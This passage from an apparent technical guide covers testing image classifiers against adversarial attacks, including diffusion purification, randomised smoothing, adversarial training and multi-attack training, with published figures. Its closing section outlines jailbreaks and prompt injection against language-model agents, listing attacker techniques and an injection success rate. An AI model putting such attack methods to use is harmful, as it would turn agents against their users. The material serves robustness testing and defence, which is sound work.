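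Sampling more copies would not close the gap. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label, the tester could be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which raises the radius to about 0.95. Reaching 1.74 with the same noise would take about four trillion unanimous copies. Raising σ to 0.75 would give the required radius at $p_A$ = 0.99, but the noise's standard deviation would then be three quarters of the range from black to white, and far fewer images would keep a 99% majority.

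Testers have to attack the model with changes the certificate doesn't cover. The attack should target the majority vote and average its gradients over many noise draws.

An error found this way may be a near tie that another sample of noise would reverse. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) checks for this by running the certification procedure on the altered image itself. The resulting radius shows how far someone could move that image before the smoothed model stopped giving the same wrong answer.

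Smoothing also moves the decision boundary. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how it removes jagged parts of the boundary and can enlarge the robust radius around an input. Smoothing with equal noise in every direction certifies only an ℓ2 ball, but other versions certify other shapes.

The vote takes a lot of compute. With 100 copies per image, a camera that classifies 30 frames a second would need 3,000 forward passes a second. Certification usually needs many more copies.

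### Filters remove fine detail

Filters try to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the model. Suppose a filter replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours in the same row. Changes of +8, −8, +8 average to 2.7, so the filter shrinks an alternating pattern by two thirds. An attacker can get around this with smoother changes. If they darken a whole region by 8, the pixels inside it are still 8 darker after filtering.

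Filters are also easy to attack with BPDA. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG compression change images only slightly, so BPDA's identity approximation works fairly well. It works much less well on diffusion purifiers, which substantially change even unmodified images, so a failed BPDA attack is poor evidence that a purifier works.

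### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) uses one as a defence called DiffPure. It first mixes the input $x$ with Gaussian noise $z$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z.$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. With α = 0.9, for example, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, while a pixel change of 8/255 shrinks to about 0.03. The noise is meant to drown out the attack so that denoising restores only the real content.

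*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* reported large gains over earlier defences, including under AutoAttack and BPDA with averaging. It also reported that the method was too slow for real-time use and did not protect against colour-related corruptions. Both limitations would affect a car that must read signs in changing light.

DiffPure was difficult to test properly because the exact gradient runs through every denoising step, and storing all the steps takes too much memory. *ADBM* (2024) instead recomputed the intermediate steps and used PGD with many noise draws. With 100 denoising steps, DiffPure kept 45.8% robust accuracy and 90.5% accuracy on unmodified images. With a different sampler, robust accuracy was 41.4% with one step and 41.2% with 100, so the extra steps added no robustness under this attack.

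#### DiffHammer and repeated attempts

In *DiffHammer*, a 2024 conference paper, Wang, Fu and colleagues identified two further problems. The first is that gradients can cancel when averaged. Suppose half of the random purifications fail when a pixel gets brighter and the other half when it gets darker. The average may then give the attack no direction, although either change would succeed half the time. Their attack looks for a large group of purifications with a shared weakness and gives more weight to that group's gradients.

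The other problem is that most earlier tests purified the final altered image only once. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs just one success. If an image has a 10% chance of being misclassified each time, it will usually be classified correctly in a single test, but it has only a 35% chance of being classified correctly in all of ten independent attempts.

For DiffPure, single evaluations put robustness against ten attempts at 59.6%, when the better estimate was 41.7%. (The paper's text appears to swap these two figures, but its theorem shows that single evaluations overestimate robustness.) In the team's CIFAR-10 tests at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, DiffPure scored as follows:

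| Attack | Average accuracy over purifications | Correct after every purification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 76.6% |
| BPDA with averaging | 76.3% | 40.8% |
| PGD with averaging | 69.8% | 41.0% |
| DiffHammer | 66.6% | 35.2% |

Almost a quarter of the images failed at least once even without an attack, so some of the fall in the last column comes from the defence's own randomness. DiffHammer's gain over PGD was 3.2 points on average and 5.8 in the worst case, much smaller than the effect of evaluating each image repeatedly.

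#### DiffBreak and exact gradients

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in how earlier attacks computed gradients. Some attacks rounded the denoising times differently on the forward and backward passes, so the gradient did not match the purifier that produced the output. For purifiers that use the original image as a guide, earlier code also left the guide's effect on the output out of the gradient. Other gradients were unreliable because they were based on too few noise draws, so the researchers ran draws in parallel and used up to 128 for each CIFAR-10 image.

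With these corrections and repeated purification, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%, lower than the DiffHammer team had found. This figure is not directly comparable with the table above, which covers only the small budget of 4/255. Kassis and colleagues also report that attack refinements designed for purifiers, including DiffHammer's, made the attacks weaker. Ordinary gradient attacks did better because they could steer the diffusion model towards producing an image that the classifier gets wrong.

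The proposed improvement is to purify an image several times and take a majority vote, so that a single unlucky purification doesn't decide the answer. This defence remained partly robust to norm-bounded attacks, but a low-frequency attack, which changes neighbouring pixels together, still reduced its robustness to about 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

*TARO* (2026) explains that the low-frequency attack uses a measure of perceptual similarity instead of a standard norm limit, so the 0% result doesn't mean that every purified image fails within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Teams have to check whether this attack fits their own threat model. It probably does if the attacker only needs the image to look normal to people.

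*TARO* also repeated the low-frequency test on two standard purifiers, and both scored 0.0%. The paper's own purifier did substantially better, including against examples transferred from a standard purifier. However, its designers ran those tests, and DiffPure also looked strong at first.

#### What purifiers remove

Later work suggests that much of the apparent protection comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random numbers the defence uses, and concluded that purifiers mainly avoid effective attack directions and cannot remove adversarial changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly found that purifiers rarely restore the clean input. On this evidence, diffusion purification is a defence that suppresses small noise, even when its output looks like a clean photograph.

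A proper test still takes a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a purifier with only nine diffusion steps, starting from 64 correctly classified images. After 100 PGD iterations, worst-case robust accuracy was 14.1%, or nine images. The test took two days on two data-centre GPUs. An earlier attempt, which trained a network to imitate the purifier, used about 2,000 GPU-hours. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reduces the memory that exact gradients need. A team that can't run such a test should not count the purifier as protection.

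### PGD training also moves the boundary

PGD training with a fixed ε has a small-noise objective, so it is a good test of whether the two categories of defence differ in practice. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to track the margins of 1,000 images during training. Under standard training on small greyscale images, the average margin rose sharply after the first epoch and then shrank, even as test accuracy improved.

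When PGD examples replaced half of each training batch, the average margin stayed much higher. On handwritten digits, the average ℓ2 margin was nearly twice as large as under standard training. The training attack used ℓ∞, so the gain carried over to another norm.

*Not So Robust After All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2023) found a larger effect on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet50, the mean ℓ2 DeepFool distance was 0.17 after standard training, 1.18 after ℓ∞ PGD training and 1.37 after ℓ2 PGD training. PGD training therefore moves the boundary, often by a lot.

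One of their smaller networks, a ResNet18, gave the opposite result. ℓ∞ training reduced its mean ℓ2 distance from 0.18 to 0.10, yet its accuracy under an ℓ∞ PGD attack rose from 7% to 57%. Garaev and colleagues question whether DeepFool is a reliable measure.

The PGD result may be the less reliable one. If 57% of images stay correctly classified under every change up to ε, the mean distance to the decision boundary must be at least 0.57ε. At the common budget of ε = 8/255, that is 0.018. DeepFool can't underestimate the distance, yet it gave a mean of only 0.014 under ℓ∞. If the researchers used that budget and measured both quantities correctly, PGD must have missed some changes that cause errors.

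An average can also hide inputs that training barely helped. Ding and colleagues measured the ℓ2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After PGD training with ε = 2.5, 37.8% had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a cap of 3, although PGD training pushed some of the other margins beyond 2.5. An ε of 2.5 is severe, since the usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5. Some of the smallest margins may also belong to misclassified images, whose margin is zero by definition.

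The two kinds of defence therefore differ in which inputs become more robust, and by how much. A histogram of minimum-norm distances can show this difference, but a test at a single perturbation budget may not. Ding and colleagues' MMA model, for example, was 2.9 points behind the PGD model trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 when both were tested at 4/255, but 0.7 points ahead at 8/255 and 6.6 points ahead at 16/255.

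### Must a defence withstand both kinds of attack?

Fidel, Bitton and colleagues (2020) argue in *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* that a defence has to make adversarial examples harder to find and push them further from the original image. It should therefore withstand both attacks guided by the loss, such as PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and attacks that search along the decision boundary. For the latter, they test with HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's predicted class. It finds a point on the boundary, estimates the boundary's direction from random samples, and moves closer to the original image.

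They built a defence for each aim. One penalises changes in the network's internal activations under random noise, which flattens the loss surface. The other, Jacobian regularisation, penalises large derivatives of the output with respect to the input, which is meant to push the boundary away. A third model combines them. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 budget of 10, accuracy was:

| Model | Carlini-Wagner | HopSkipJump, targeted | PGD on the model itself | PGD examples from the undefended model |
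|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4% | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| Flattened loss | 69% | 29% | 79% | 21% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 10% | 58% | 7% | 60% |
| Both | 63% | 68% | 67% | 22% |

The flattened model supports this argument because it appears robust against the Carlini-Wagner attack but does worse than the undefended model against HopSkipJump. A tester who used only loss-based attacks would have missed this weakness.

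The results are much weaker evidence for the combined defence. The defended model was only 22% accurate on PGD examples made for the undefended model, but 67% accurate against PGD with full access to its own weights, so the white-box search had failed. Its accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack also barely changed, from 64% to 63%, when the budget rose from 3 to 10. Both results suggest that the defence masks gradients.

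HopSkipJump was too weak to settle the question. At a budget 20 times the usual one, it left the undefended model 44% accurate, while Carlini-Wagner left it 4% accurate. The combined model's 68% accuracy under HopSkipJump may therefore be mostly due to the search stopping early.

Fidel and colleagues are right that testers need both loss-based and boundary-based attacks. However, making adversarial examples harder to find is a poor aim for a defence, because the errors remain and a better search could find them. A boundary-based attack is most useful for checking whether a loss-based attack has missed any of these errors.

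### Matching the attack to the defence

Which target is more useful depends on the deployment. If a team can justify a particular perturbation budget, it can train for that budget directly with fixed-budget training or TRADES. Otherwise, a method that adapts the budget to each input is a better starting point. Every trained model still needs testing with the full battery of attacks, plus the attack listed in the table as most relevant to its defence.

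| Defence | Target | Attack that tests it fairly | Attack that flatters it | Deployment it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA training | Distance to each input's nearest error, up to a cap | FMN and FAB for the whole curve, plus Auto-PGD at several budgets | PGD at one large budget, where rivals trained at smaller budgets do badly | Attack size is uncertain and accuracy on ordinary inputs matters |
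| DeepFool-based margin training | Length of DeepFool's path | FMN, FAB and Auto-PGD | DeepFool | Ordinary accuracy is the main aim and extra margin is a bonus |
| TRADES | Change in output within ε, to reduce boundary error | Targeted Auto-PGD and Square Attack | Short PGD, or a poorly tuned Carlini-Wagner attack | The team can justify ε and wants to control the cost in ordinary accuracy |
| Fixed-budget PGD training | Worst loss within ε | AutoAttack at ε, then larger budgets and other norms | FGSM, or PGD at a budget below the training ε | The team has measured a limit on the change |
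| Noise augmentation | Average loss under random noise | Auto-PGD | More random noise | Sensor noise with no attacker |
| Randomised smoothing | Majority class under Gaussian noise | PGD on the smoothed classifier with many noise draws, in ℓ2 and in the threat model's norm | PGD that follows a single noise draw | An ℓ2 guarantee is useful and there is time for many forward passes |
| Filtering | Fine detail in the input | BPDA through the filter, and low-frequency changes | Examples made without the filter | Removing known sensor or transmission noise |
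| Diffusion purification | Return to a natural-looking image | Exact gradients, many noise draws, repeated purification and low-frequency changes | BPDA with an identity approximation, scored on one purification | Offline processing with limited resubmission, as an extra layer only |

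## Choosing attacks for adversarial training

A test attacks each image once, but adversarial training attacks every training image in every epoch. Training on 50,000 images for 100 epochs therefore requires five million attacks. The traffic-sign team's processor handles 2,000 queries a second. A one-step attack plus the weight update takes four queries per image, so the run would finish in under three hours. With AutoAttack, which takes up to 9,700 queries per image, the same run could take nine months.

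Training also needs a different result from the attack. A test attack can stop at the first error it finds, whereas training needs the change with the highest loss. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, explain this with Danskin's theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y),$$

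where $\delta^*$ is the worst change in the set. To reduce the worst-case loss, training can therefore find the worst input and update the weights on it. The theorem doesn't strictly apply when the attack finds only an approximate maximum, as it does in practice. An attack such as FAB, which stops just across the decision boundary, is a poor choice here because the loss there may be far below the maximum.

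### Single-step training and its sudden collapse

Training on FGSM takes the least compute, and FGSM finds the worst change to the input if the loss is close to linear within the perturbation budget, but training can destroy that linearity. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, call the result catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the one-step attack.

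*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) records a typical case on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A team that monitored only FGSM accuracy would have thought the model had improved greatly.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights every 100 batches to see the collapse in more detail. Between one checkpoint and the next, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80%. Robust accuracy measured with three-step PGD rose to 86%, so that attack also failed to detect the collapse.

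Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and this average stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the collapsed weights back towards the robust ones.

Researchers disagree about what the network learns during the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a trigger pattern. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it as overfitting to a weak attack. The paper also reports the same collapse with one-step DeepFool, so the problem is not specific to FGSM.

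Starting FGSM from a random point within the budget often prevents the collapse. Wong and colleagues obtained these results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training attack | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| The same, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
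| The same, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

"Fast is better than free" (Wong et al., 2020) describes single-step FGSM training as being as effective as PGD training. This is true compared with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published, but the paper's own PGD run scored 4.6 percentage points higher than its best FGSM run.

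The random start also stops working at larger budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. They argue that randomness helps only because it makes the average change shorter, which keeps the linear approximation accurate. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness scored 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

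Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that rewards a high value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is a random change within the budget. The value is 1 when the gradient points the same way throughout the set, so that one step is enough. Other remedies adapt the step size or reuse changes from earlier in training, according to the overview in *SORA* (2026).

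Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under 10-step PGD on validation images drops more than 8 points below its best value. The underlying training method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four with it. The threshold matters a lot. On one random seed, a threshold of 8 points gave 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later and gave 7.9%.

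Four successful runs are also consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%, as Pan notes. One collapsed run kept a high validation score under PGD, so the guard would not have detected it. The guard doesn't fix plain FGSM training either, because the running average eventually loses its robustness there too.

### How many steps, and how large a budget

A PGD attack with $N$ steps takes $2N$ queries per image, and the weight update takes two more. Seven-step training therefore takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and ten-step training about eleven times as much.

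Seven PGD steps may be enough for training at 8/255. Wong and colleagues got 50.7% robust accuracy with seven steps, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 50.5% with ten in a very similar set-up, although a comparison between papers can't rule out a small benefit from the extra steps. Using several steps instead of one makes a much larger difference, especially at large budgets. At 16/255, with early stopping, training with FGSM from a random start reached 22.2%, and training with ten-step PGD reached 30.7%.

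Better single-step methods have closed most of the gap at 8/255. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with more than 20 methods, keeping the checkpoint with the best accuracy under 10-step PGD:

| Training method | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| N-FGSM, with a larger random start | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 s |
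| NuAT, with a penalty on changes in the output | 81.0% | 50.1% | 2,937 s |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 s |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 s |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. However, the fast methods also used weight averaging, so the fairer comparison is with the last row, where PGD still leads by 0.4 points. NuAT needs only 42% of the training time, but on CIFAR-100 it averaged 14.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 26.9% for PGD with weight averaging. A team should therefore test a fast method on its own data before relying on it.

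The training budget ε should normally be the one the threat model justifies. In the PGD tests by Ding and colleagues, increasing ε from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 16.2 points and raised accuracy under attacks of 16/255 by 10.4 points.

Suppose a share $q$ of the inputs in service will be attacked at 16/255 and the rest will be unmodified. If every error costs the same, the larger training budget is better only when

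$$10.4\,q > 16.2\,(1-q),$$

which means that attackers would have to alter more than 61% of all inputs. If an error under attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 1.5%.

### Training on several attacks at once

A model that has to withstand $K$ kinds of attack can train on them in several ways. Let $A_k(x)$ be the altered input that attack $k$ returns. The most direct method trains on the worst result for each input:

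$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_k L\big(\theta, A_k(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Another trains on the average over the attacks:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \frac{1}{K}\sum_k L\big(\theta, A_k(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Multi steepest descent, by Maini and colleagues, combines the norms inside a single attack. At every step it tries the steepest move $v_p$ under each norm $p$, projects the result into that norm's ball, and keeps whichever candidate has the highest loss:

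$$\delta_p^{t+1} = \Pi_p\big(\delta^t + v_p(\delta^t)\big), \qquad \delta^{t+1} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{t+1}} L\big(\theta, x + \delta_p^{t+1}, y\big).$$

Sampling methods run only one attack per training step. They draw attack $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and train on $L(\theta, A_k(x), y)$. Random sampling keeps the probabilities fixed, while adaptive sampling changes them during training, for example by favouring attacks that the model is currently weak against.

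With $N$-step attacks, the approximate costs are:

| Method | Queries per image and training step | 3 attacks, 10 steps | 21 attacks, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst attack per input | $2KN + K + 2$ | 65 | 443 |
| Average over attacks | $2KN + 2K$ | 66 | 462 |
| Multi steepest descent | $(K+2)N + 2$ | 52 | Suits norm attacks only |
| Random or adaptive sampling | $2N + 2$ | 22 | 22 |

Multi steepest descent saves queries because all the norms share one gradient, and each candidate then needs only a forward pass. It also gave the best results in Maini and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10:

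| Training method | No attack | ℓ∞, ε = 0.03 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ1, ε = 12 | Correct under all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst attack per input | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average over attacks | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Surprisingly, averaging beat the worst-case method in the last column, even though the worst-case method is designed to improve that figure. On handwritten digits, the worst-case method did better than averaging, with 42.1% against 34.9%, while multi steepest descent reached 58.4%. Both simpler methods were also hard to tune. On digits, the worst-case method exceeded 40% in only a tenth of the settings tried.

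Gradient masking explains part of this. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* shows that networks trained on digits learn to ignore any pixel value below the ℓ∞ budget. Most pixels in these images are black, so small ℓ∞ changes to them have no effect. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack could push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD doesn't find these changes. Training loss then falls because PGD misses the network's errors, and only gradient-free attacks reveal them.

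Even without masking, one model rarely does as well as several specialised ones. In the same paper's CIFAR-10 tests, models trained separately for each attack type kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks. A single model, trained on whichever attack was stronger on each example, kept 61.1% accuracy when it had to withstand both.

### Calibrated Adversarial Sampling

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, wanted to train a model on 21 attacks with the compute needed to train on one. The attacks include one for each of the three norms, one limited by perceptual similarity, and 17 that imitate effects such as snow, blur, JPEG compression and wood grain.

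They first measured how tuning on one attack affects robustness to the others. Starting from a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, they tuned it on one attack after another for three epochs each and recorded every change in robust accuracy in a matrix. They report that the entries sum to −0.355, where 0.01 is one percentage point. The detailed 11-attack matrix in the appendix sums to −1.578, an average loss of 1.3 points per entry. The totals don't match, but both are negative, so the tuning reduced robust accuracy on average.

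Some attacks were much better to train on than others. In the detailed matrix, the changes after tuning on Gabor noise, a pattern of wavy stripes, sum to +0.711, compared with −0.991 for JPEG compression and −1.189 for wood grain. Tuning on ℓ∞ raised ℓ2 accuracy by 7.7 points, while tuning on ℓ2 lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 10.5 points. The order of tuning may explain part of that difference, since later tuning can undo earlier gains.

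#### The bandit rule

Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS) uses these interactions to decide which attack to run next. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must divide plays between the slot machine that has paid best so far and machines that might turn out to be better. The reward for attack $v$ is

$$R_v = -w_v\, b_v + \sum_{k \ne v} w_k\, \frac{n_{v,k}}{\sum_j n_{j,k}}\, \log\frac{L_k^{\text{prev}}}{L_k^{\text{curr}}}.$$

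The weights $w$ represent how much each attack matters to the user. The slope $b_v$ measures how quickly the logarithm of attack $v$'s own loss has been rising or falling over its recent uses. The sum attributes changes in the other losses to attack $v$. Here, $L_k^{\text{prev}}$ and $L_k^{\text{curr}}$ are the losses at the last two uses of attack $k$, and $n_{v,k}$ is the number of times attack $v$ ran between them.

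Suppose the loss under fog falls from 1.2 to 1.0 between two uses of fog, and four of the ten steps in between used snow. With a fog weight of 1, the credit for snow is 0.4 × log 1.2, or about 0.07. Snow gets this credit even if blur, which was used in the other six steps, caused all of the improvement, so the rule needs many steps to identify which attack helps.

CAS then draws the next attack with probability

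$$\pi_v \propto w_v\left(e^{\alpha R_v} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log \sum_j N_j}{N_v}}\right),$$

where $N_v$ is the number of times it has used attack $v$. The square root keeps neglected attacks in play. After 1,000 steps it equals 1.18 for an attack used ten times and 0.37 for one used 100 times. The constant α, set to 10 in the main tests, controls how strongly CAS favours attacks with high rewards. Each update also includes the loss on the unmodified image, with a weight of one ninth.

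#### Results against other methods

The researchers fine-tuned networks for ten epochs and scored them by their weighted average accuracy across all 21 attacks. The three norm attacks made up half the weight on the two CIFAR datasets, while snow, blur and fog made up half on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Average training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
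| No fine-tuning | 33.5% | 16.6% | 40.2% | None |
| Fixed rotation through the attacks | 51.2% | 27.1% | 53.0% | 2,375 s |
| Random sampling | 51.4% | 27.5% | 55.9% | 2,387 s |
| Adaptive sampling by lowest robust accuracy | 51.5% | 27.6% | 56.3% | 2,391 s |
| Average over attacks | 51.5% | 27.4% | 56.3% | 47,241 s |
| PCGrad, which reconciles conflicting gradients | 52.1% | 28.1% | 57.6% | 47,824 s |
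| CAS | 51.8% | 28.0% | 57.8% | 2,408 s |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from training on many attacks, whatever the rule for choosing between them. On CIFAR-10, CAS beat adaptive sampling by 0.3 points, less than the standard deviation between CAS's runs. Its lead of 1.4 points on SVHN is more convincing. PCGrad did slightly better than CAS on both CIFAR sets but took 20 times as long. CAS had the highest accuracy on unmodified images on all three datasets.

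The credit for effects on other attacks seems to matter. Without it, CAS scored 51.4% on CIFAR-10 and 55.8% on SVHN, about the same as random sampling.

These scores are averages, so they don't measure how many images the model classified correctly under all 21 attacks. Every method also trained on the attacks used to test it. Wang and colleagues ran CAS on MultiRobustBench too, where it scored higher than a rival method on one network architecture and lower on three, by 0.3 to 2.5 points. On one of those three, it used about a twelfth of the rival's compute. CAS therefore suits a team with many attacks and little compute, but the evidence for multi steepest descent is better for a team that needs worst-case robustness to a few norms.

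### Keeping whole attack families for the final test

A model can learn to resist its training attack without becoming robust to other attacks in the same perturbation set. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on ℓ1 PGD and then ran three attacks within the same ℓ1 budget of 12:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ℓ1 PGD, the training attack | 69.1% |
| Random black and white pixels | 35.5% |
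| Pointwise attack, which uses no gradients | 8.4% |
| Worst result for each image | 7.9% |

Reusing the training attack inflated the result by 61 points. Even random noise did more damage than the attack the model had trained on.

Choosing a checkpoint can inflate results in the same way. Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint that did best under 10-step PGD, and one method, ELLE, averaged 50.7% accuracy under that attack but only 32.5% under AutoAttack. Its AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 points across runs, so accuracy under PGD must have greatly overstated the robustness of at least one checkpoint.

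Before training starts, the team should reserve at least one whole family of attacks, such as weather or geometric changes, and some search methods for the final test. It should not use the reserved attacks to choose ε, a checkpoint or a training method. If the team changes the model because of a reserved attack's result, that attack has become part of training, and the next final test needs a new one.

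The reserved attack family should differ substantially from the training attacks. On handwritten digits, Maini and colleagues left ℓ2 attacks out of multi steepest descent, and accuracy under ℓ2 PGD fell by only 2%. This small drop is weak evidence that the model would resist unfamiliar attacks, because training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks already covers many changes similar to those ℓ2 attacks make.

Combining different types of attack makes a harder test than using one at a time. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* tested models trained on both rotations and ℓ∞ changes. When the attacker could mix the two instead of choosing one, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on digits.

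Holding a family of attacks out of training makes the product worse if the system will certainly meet that family in use. The traffic-sign team could leave fog out while it compares training methods, then include fog when it trains the final model. The final test would still need something the model hasn't been trained on, such as snow stuck to the sign.

### Continual training as new attacks appear

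The matrix experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that tuning a model on new attacks that appear after its release is risky. Their description implies that each round of tuning started from the weights the previous round left. If so, the entries for one tested attack add up to the total change in robustness to that attack over the whole sequence. Nine of the 11 totals in the detailed matrix are negative, and the average is a loss of 14 points. The network therefore ended up less robust to most of these attacks than it was at the start, even though it had trained on all of them.

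Wang and colleagues attribute this to the weights moving too far. Let $R_{\text{avg}}$ be the average worst-case loss over an old and a new attack, and $\Delta\theta$ the change in the weights during tuning on the new one. For small moves, a sufficient condition for $R_{\text{avg}}$ not to rise is

$$\|\Delta\theta\| < \frac{2\,\|\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\| \cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}, \qquad \psi < 90°,$$

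where ψ is the angle between the gradients of the average loss and the new attack's loss, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the average loss. With a gradient of length 1 and a curvature of 10, the weights can safely move 0.2 if the gradients agree completely, but only 0.1 if they are 60° apart. Beyond 90°, the condition offers no safe distance at all.

Switching between attacks often seems to prevent most of the damage. The fixed rotation in the results table also trains on one attack at a time, but it returns to each attack repeatedly instead of dropping it after three epochs. It raised average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 18 points. A team that adds a new attack should therefore keep training on the old ones.

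Even then, training against some attacks can weaken a model against others. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned with larger and larger sets of attacks, average robustness rose steadily, but robustness to attacks under the three norms declined slightly. Adding edge, fog and texture attacks also slightly weakened the model against wood grain, elastic warps and the pixel attack.

Training separate copies of the model is another way to limit the conflict. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy for each task, such as ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks or unmodified images. It keeps a running average of the copies' weights and periodically resets every copy to that average. A new attack could get its own copy, but each copy adds computation to training, and the published versions use only two or three.

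After any update, the team should restore the previous weights if robustness to an important old attack has dropped by more than the normal variation between runs. Before training on a new attack, the team should also test the current model on it, because an attack the developers didn't consider when building the model is an ideal held-out test.

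## Choosing attacks for language models and agents

The attacks described so far change pixel values, and they succeed when a classifier picks the wrong class. A language model reads text or a web page and writes an answer. An agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as a browser or an email account, also takes actions. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something that its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the model reads, to make it act against its user's interests.

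Text has no natural norm for measuring the size of a change, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. The threat model therefore specifies where the attacker can write, such as an email or an advertising slot, and usually allows any text there. Attackers may reframe a request, translate it, spread it over several turns, or imitate a trusted source. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that omitting one technique can make a test overstate robustness, even if the test adapts the others well.

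Gradients also help less than they do with images, because text is made of separate tokens (words or pieces of words) and can't be changed by small amounts. One standard gradient attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. Most testers instead use methods that generate ordinary text and adjust it based on the model's replies.

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of test scenarios in which the attack works.

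### Fixed test sets, automated search and human testers

A fixed test set is a list of stored attacks that a team replays after every change to the model, its instructions or its tools. For example, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes planting the same message in 949 runs of an agent built on the company's Beam model. The attack succeeded in 3.1% of those runs, and in 0.3% after Reflection added a short policy to the agent's instructions. Only the policy had changed, so the drop is good evidence that the policy helps against that message. Reflection states that the result does not cover attackers who adapt.

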